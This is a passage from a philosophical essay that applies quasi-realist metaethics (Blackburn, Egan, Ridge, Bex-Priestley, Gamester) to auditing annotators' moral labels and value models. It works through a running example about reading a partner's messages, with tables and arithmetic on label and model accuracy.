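Averaging doesn't produce a position between theirs either. A chatbot that reproduced the 85/15 split would tell 85% of users that reading the messages is wrong and the other 15% that it is all right. A would think it misleads the 15%, and C would think it misleads the 85%. Both could accept a chatbot that tells every user that most people surveyed called this wrong and some did not. But that only reports opinion, so it doesn't tell a user whether she should apologise to her partner.

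Differences in liking are easier to handle, because the developer can let each user choose a style. A person who dislikes exclamation marks has no complaint if somebody else's chatbot uses them. But A may well complain if C's chatbot tells him he can read his partner's messages, because A thinks nobody should do that without an agreement.

The developer may still use a percentage or a majority verdict for one of the reasons given earlier: to describe public opinion, to weigh the labels as evidence or to respect the annotators' authority. Coyne notes that, if the annotators have authority, those on the losing side have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on a range of issues and can expect to win some of them. The 15 have less reason to accept it if they lose on every story about privacy. The developer could give any of the three reasons whether the annotators disagree in attitude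 or in belief.

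## Deciding when a label or a value model is mistaken

Under quasi-realism, annotator A, who condemns the message-reading, can call annotator C's opposite label mistaken. An auditor needs more than this because she also has to doubt verdicts she currently accepts, including her own.

### What "I may be wrong" means to an expressivist

A can sensibly say that she thinks the message-reading is wrong but may be mistaken, though she can't sensibly say that it is wrong and that she is mistaken to think so. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2022) points out that minimalism about truth doesn't explain this doubt. Minimalism lets A restate her verdict as "it is true that the message-reading is wrong", but that gives her no way to think that the truth may differ from her verdict. A realist can say that A's belief may not match the moral facts, but an expressivist, who thinks that her judgment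 is fundamentally an attitude, needs another explanation.

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn explains what it is to think that one's own moral view may be mistaken. He lists qualities he admires in people who form moral opinions: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people fall short in these respects and form bad opinions as a result, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. On this account, when A thinks she may be wrong, she thinks some change she would count as an improvement might lead her to drop her view. For instance, she may suspect that she would judge differently if she knew more about why people read their partners' messages.

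Blackburn's account describes what A is thinking when she doubts herself, not what makes a view mistaken. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains that an expressivist can answer the second question briefly. A's judgment is mistaken if reading the messages isn't wrong, and whether it is wrong is a moral question.

A's idea of an improvement may change. She may think now that she needs only more information, and then decide, once she has it, that she should also judge less angrily. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, considers whether she should assess such a series of changes by her present standards, her standards at the end, or her standards at each stage. He chooses her standards at each stage, because she has no rational way to give up a view that survives every series of this kind.

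Gamester makes this idea precise. An outlook is everything that a person thinks about right and wrong, including what she thinks about how to form moral views. Outlook *x* is accessible from outlook *y* if either of these holds:

- *x* is better than *y* by *y*'s own standards
- some outlook *z* is better than *y* by *y*'s standards, and *x* is accessible from *z*

A person's view is stable if it belongs to her present outlook and to every outlook accessible from it.

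Gamester notes that a person improving her views may be able to reach several settled outlooks that disagree. If A reads about controlling partners and then about infidelity, she may settle on one view of the message-reading, but on another if she reads the same material in the reverse order. She may also never settle, because some further improvement always reverses her verdict.

### Egan's objection

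In 2007 Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepted that Blackburn's account explains many ordinary worries about moral error. He argued that it fails for fundamental moral error, which is a mistaken moral view that its holder would keep through every change the holder counts as an improvement. Applied to A, the argument runs as follows:

1. Other people can make fundamental moral errors. Gibbard imagines a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims only to maximise suffering. No change that Caligula would welcome would turn him against torture, but he is still mistaken about it.
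2. Suppose that A's view of the message-reading is stable too, so that no change she would count as an improvement would lead her to drop it.
3. On Blackburn's account, A's view is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to drop it.
4. So A's view can't be both stable and mistaken. She can work this out without looking at any evidence about the message-reading or about herself.
5. A can still think that Caligula's view, or C's, is both stable and mistaken, because she need not accept their ideas of improvement.
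6. A therefore has a guarantee against a kind of error that anyone else might make. This is the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid.

Ridge adds that the position may be incoherent when several people hold it, because every other quasi-realist can correctly infer that she has the same special guarantee.

### The replies and what they concede

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan's argument confuses two claims. The first is that a view is true if no change that *is* an improvement would undermine it. The second is that a view is true if no change that its holder would *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn concedes the first but rejects the second, which Egan needs, because a person's standards may be so poor that she would refuse the changes that would correct her.

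Ridge agrees that Egan slips between the two claims, but he thinks Blackburn hasn't answered the underlying challenge, which is for expressivists to explain what state of mind "my view is stable, but I may be mistaken" expresses. According to Bex-Priestley, Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that no consistent state of mind fits. A would have to believe that no change she considers an improvement would alter her view, while also approving of some process of change that she believes might alter it. These attitudes conflict because the changes she approves of are the ones she considers improvements. Köhler grants that A can consistently have the matching thought about C.

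Ridge's own answer depends on the difference between "would" and "could". He is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he isn't completely certain that it couldn't float. Similarly, A can believe that no improvement *would* change her mind while allowing that one *could*, in some remote situation she hasn't entirely ruled out. Her doubt concerns those remote situations, so it doesn't contradict her belief that the view is stable.

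A critic can restate the objection for a view that no improvement could overturn. Ridge concedes that an expressivist who was certain she held such a view couldn't think it mistaken, though she could think someone else's was. He replies that she shouldn't be certain. Even the view that pleasure is sometimes good as an end conflicts with theories that intelligent people defend, so nobody should give it a probability of exactly 1. He admits that his answer assumes an expressivist account of degrees of moral certainty, which remains in dispute, as an earlier section explained.

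Bex-Priestley argues that the problem arises even without such certainty. A may not know whether her view is stable, but she can ask what would follow if it were. He thinks an expressivist has to accept that, necessarily, if her own judgment is stable, then it is true. To deny this conditional, she would have to think it possible both that no change she approves of could dislodge the judgment and that some change she approves of might. A realist can easily deny it. Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realism, as Blackburn first described it, fails because realists can make a moral claim that expressivists can't.

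Bex-Priestley doesn't think this does much harm. A can still doubt every one of her views, and she can learn from people who are better at moral inquiry than she is. She just can't think that she holds a false view and could never correct it by any route she would accept. She also has good evidence that other people can correct their mistakes, since few of them resemble Caligula. He even sees an advantage for expressivists, who don't have to answer a sceptic's suggestion that they are hopelessly cut off from the moral truth.

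Expressivists could refine Blackburn's approach, sometimes called the approved-change strategy, by appealing to the verdict of an ideally improved judge. Egan attacked only a simpler version. The objection to this one is that it commits expressivists to a particular moral theory, on which right and wrong depend on what an ideal observer or adviser would think. Bex-Priestley denies that ideal observers' responses *make* moral claims true, and says only that the best observers believe what is true. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the claim that truth and the ideal verdict must always agree is already substantial, and many moral philosophers would reject it.

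Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons instead deny that quasi-realists have to make sense of all these thoughts, because they think some belong to metaethics and not to morality. They thus give up part of what people seem to think about their own fallibility. Their reply also seems too quick, since someone who learns how sincerely slaveholders defended slavery may wonder, without doing any metaethics, whether she is in a similar position.

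In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) treats smugness as a vice that people show when they argue with each other. The opposite vice is a craven lack of confidence, and virtue lies between the two. He thinks someone isn't smug if she doesn't ask the other person to be more open to persuasion than she is herself. People who bother to talk to each other normally assume that their disagreement isn't fundamental, and Lenman thinks they are usually right. But he concedes that rational aliens with horrible and utterly different morals are "not really" wrong, just very different. He accepts only the modest kind of objectivity that people need to settle how to live together.

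Gamester considers all these replies inadequate. His own reply is that when reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it is indeterminate which is right. If neither A nor C is determinately right, A has no privileged position. But A then has to stop saying that C is definitely mistaken, which an auditor may be reluctant to do.

Bex-Priestley's argument seems the hardest to answer, since it doesn't assume a dogmatic annotator or rely on an ambiguous use of "improvement". The dispute matters less for checking other people's labels, because Egan and Köhler both accept that an expressivist can call another person's stable view mistaken. The expressivist's difficulty arises when she assesses views she shares.

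### Five ways for a label to be mistaken

Suppose that the story now says that Robin and Robin's partner never agreed to share their phones. The auditor thinks that Robin acted wrongly. Five annotators tick "not wrong", each for a different reason:

- Dana meant to tick "wrong". Her label is a slip.
- Eli overlooked the sentence about the phones and thought that the couple had an agreement. His label rests on a false factual premise.
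- Fay ticked "wrong" for a story that is the same except that the partner reads Robin's messages. Her verdicts are inconsistent.
- Gus would change his mind if he talked to people whose partners had secretly read their messages, and he would be glad to have learned from them. His view would not survive improvement.
- Hana would keep her view through every change that she would count as an improvement. If the auditor is right about Robin, Hana has made a fundamental moral error.

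Unlike B in the previous section, who filled in a detail that the story left out, Eli made a mistake about the text.

| Kind of error | In a preference model | In a latent-truth model | For a quasi-realist auditor | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip (Dana) | Noise in recording a choice | An error, and the kind that the model handles best | A label that doesn't express Dana's judgment | Show her the label and ask if she meant it |
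| False factual premise (Eli) | A real choice, but about a different act | An error, unless most annotators misread the story too | A mistake that need not count against his norms | Point out the fact and ask again |
| Inconsistency (Fay) | Noise, or a sign that she sees a relevant difference | Two separate items, whose hidden answers need not match | A mistake in at least one of her two verdicts | Give her pairs of stories that differ only in details she considers irrelevant |
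| View that would not survive improvement (Gus) | His present preference, and no error | An error only if other annotators outweigh him | A mistake that he could come to recognise | Offer information and arguments that he would welcome, then see whether he changes his mind and approves of the change |
| Fundamental moral error (Hana) | No error at all | An error if she is in the minority, or the hidden answer if she is in the majority | A mistake, by the auditor's own moral verdict | None that uses only Hana's answers; the auditor has to argue that the act is wrong |

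Even a developer who treats labels purely as preferences should look for slips, because they distort the measured share of people who hold each view. If 80% of people disapprove of an act and each annotator has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box, about 77% of annotators will label the act "wrong". Slips reduce the majority's share more when agreement is higher, so they make a population look more divided than it is.

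Fay's two labels can't both be right, but the conflict doesn't show which one to change. The auditor can ask Fay, who may resolve it by deciding that both acts are acceptable. Her labels would then be consistent, but the auditor would think both were mistaken.

The test for Gus is the hardest to run, because people also change their minds when they are tired, flattered or outnumbered, and those changes are not evidence of error. Before the test, the auditor should ask Gus what would put him in a better position to judge. Afterwards, she should ask whether he considers the change an improvement, and ask again some weeks later. This follows Ridge's stage-by-stage reading, since Gus assesses each change by the standards he has at the time.

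This kind of test can show that a view is unstable but can't show that it is stable, because the auditor can try only a few of the changes that might matter. Hana may be like Gus and just not have heard the argument that would change her mind. Lenman advises great caution in calling any human disagreement fundamental, because people are always far from fully informed and only imperfectly rational. An auditor who takes his advice will say only that Hana's view has survived the tests so far.

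If nearly everyone shares Hana's view, a latent-truth model treats it as correct, and the votes alone can't show that it's mistaken because of the reversal problem described earlier.

The auditor should test the labels she agrees with as well as those she rejects. Suppose that she accepts 850 of 1,000 labels and rejects 150, and that 10% of annotators change their answer whenever someone questions it. If she questions only the 150, about 15 labels will move towards her view and none away from it, which will seem to confirm her view. If she questions all 1,000, about 85 will move away from her view and 15 towards it. Testing both groups also uncovers labels that are right by luck. For example, if the auditor thinks an act is wrong, and C ticked "wrong" by accident when he meant to tick "not wrong", his label matches her verdict even though he disagrees with it.

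### A model's mismatches and its labels' errors

A value model can also fail to match its labels, and the auditor should keep such mismatches apart from errors in the labels themselves. Suppose that a classifier matches 90% of the binary labels in a test set and that 85% of those labels are right. The classifier gives the right answer when it matches a right label, and also when it departs from a wrong one, because only two answers are possible. If the two kinds of error are independent, the classifier is right

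0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

or 78% of the time. Without independence, the result depends on which labels the classifier fails to match. For 1,000 items, the possibilities range as follows:

| Where the 100 mismatches fall | Matches with right labels | Departures from wrong labels | Share of items the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on right labels | 750 | 0 | 75% |
| Independently of label errors | 765 | 15 | 78% |
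| All on wrong labels | 850 | 100 | 95% |

If *m* is the share of labels that the model matches, *r* the share that are right, and *x* the share of items on which the label is wrong and the model departs from it, then

share the model gets right = *m* + *r* − 1 + 2*x*

Here the model's accuracy is 0.75 + 2*x*, where *x* can be anything from 0 to 0.10. The auditor can estimate *x* by reading the mismatches. If she sides with the model in 40 of the 100 mismatches, *x* is 0.04 and the model is right 83% of the time.

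The kind of label error affects where the model is likely to fall in this range. Slips like Dana's follow no pattern, so a model that has learned the general pattern of the labels will tend not to reproduce them and may be more accurate than the labels. The model also learns any prejudice that most annotators share, because it is part of that pattern, and its remaining mismatches with the labels are then mostly its own errors. A match rate of 90% is possible in either case.

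Raising the match rate doesn't always help either. A model that matches every label is right exactly 85% of the time, so matching them all would improve a model that had been right 78% of the time but worsen one that had been right 95% of the time.

The formula holds only for two categories. With three, as in Delphi, a model can disagree with a wrong label and still be wrong.

Anyone can check the 90% by counting, whatever they think about morality. But if the labels are read purely as preferences, the 85% has no meaning, because the labels record what people favour and there is nothing further for them to get right. At most, a developer could call a label "right" when it accurately records the annotator's choice.

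For a quasi-realist, the 85% figure does have a meaning, but stating it is a moral judgment. Calling a label of "wrong" correct means saying that the act was wrong. An auditor who says that 850 of 1,000 labels are correct therefore takes a moral position on the acts, even if she hasn't read every story. She may have judged a random sample of 200 and accepted 170 of the labels, which would put the true figure, by her standards, between about 80% and 90%.

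The auditor may instead rely on the annotators' record on other items. *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology* (Valencia Pacheco, 2023) argues that expressivists can explain evidence and reliability for moral judgments through a non-accidental connection with truth. If so, a quasi-realist can treat an annotator's good record as evidence about her next label. But the auditor must still make moral judgments to decide that the record was good.

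A second auditor who shares C's norms might accept only 700 of the same 1,000 labels. Assuming the same match rate and independent errors, he would calculate that the model is right 66% of the time. Both auditors' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about how to treat other people's privacy. A developer who publishes such a figure should therefore publish the auditor's verdicts and reasons with it. A realist auditor should publish his too, since he also reaches the figure by making moral judgments, although he would say they describe facts.

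### When a population's stable attitudes set the standard

Egan's paper concerns a single person's doubts, but his problem has a parallel in the design of value models. Suppose a developer wants to improve on her annotators' first answers. She removes slips, corrects factual mistakes, asks the annotators to resolve inconsistencies and gives them time to learn and reflect. She then trains the model on their final verdicts and defines an error as any departure from those verdicts.

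The developer now has a way to deal with annotators like Dana, Eli, Fay and Gus. But if the whole population shares a view and would keep it through every change that the population counts as an improvement, her system must, by definition, treat that view as correct. The same system can treat another population's equally stable view as mistaken simply because it differs.

In the earlier example of a society that accepts slavery, the audit would find no error in the labels if nothing the annotators would count as an improvement would change their minds about slavery.

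Bex-Priestley's defence of expressivism doesn't show that this system is harmless. His defence relies on people who keep doubting and revising their views and may find that they were wrong, but when a model is fitted to one round of settled verdicts, those verdicts are no longer revised. The system's definition of error also depends on one group's standards, whereas he insists that expressivism doesn't make moral truth depend on anybody's mind.

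The developer might follow Ridge and give a probability below 1 to the claim that the population's settled view is right. This is a sensible start, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1. But a probability of 0.99 won't change either unless she also says what would count as evidence against the view. More labels from the same people wouldn't count, since she already knows what they will say.

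Lenman's test reveals another fault in this standard. A chatbot trained on it may press users to reconsider their views, while the developer accepts no correction from users outside the chosen population. The developer would then be asking users for more humility than she shows. She also cannot dismiss these outsiders as too distant to argue with, as Lenman dismisses his aliens, because they may be neighbours, immigrants or the people whom the population mistreats.

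The developer's metaethics doesn't cause this problem, because a realist who adopted the same definition of error would build the same system, and expressivists don't have to adopt that definition.

The developer can also reply that auditors can keep their verdicts separate from the training data. Before seeing any labels, they could judge 200 stories, write down their reasons and store both the verdicts and the reasons where no training process can access them. If they condemn slavery and the model rates it acceptable, they can report a moral error even though the model matches its labels perfectly. The Delphi researchers did something similar when they tested their system against their own view of human rights. If the developer later trains on the auditors' verdicts, she will need a new set of verdicts for the next audit.

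This reply is sound, but auditors can find only the errors they don't share. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the auditors agree with the annotators about 60 of them and judge everything else correctly. They will report 90 errors and call 91% of the labels right, when the true figure is 85%. Their results won't reveal the other 60 errors. If the auditors' mistakes are stable, further reflection by standards they accept won't reveal those errors either, so Egan's problem now arises for the auditors rather than the annotators.

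A second panel of people who reject some of the first panel's views may find some of what the first panel missed. It will also dispute some verdicts the first panel got right, so someone will have to make a moral judgment about which panel to believe on each story.
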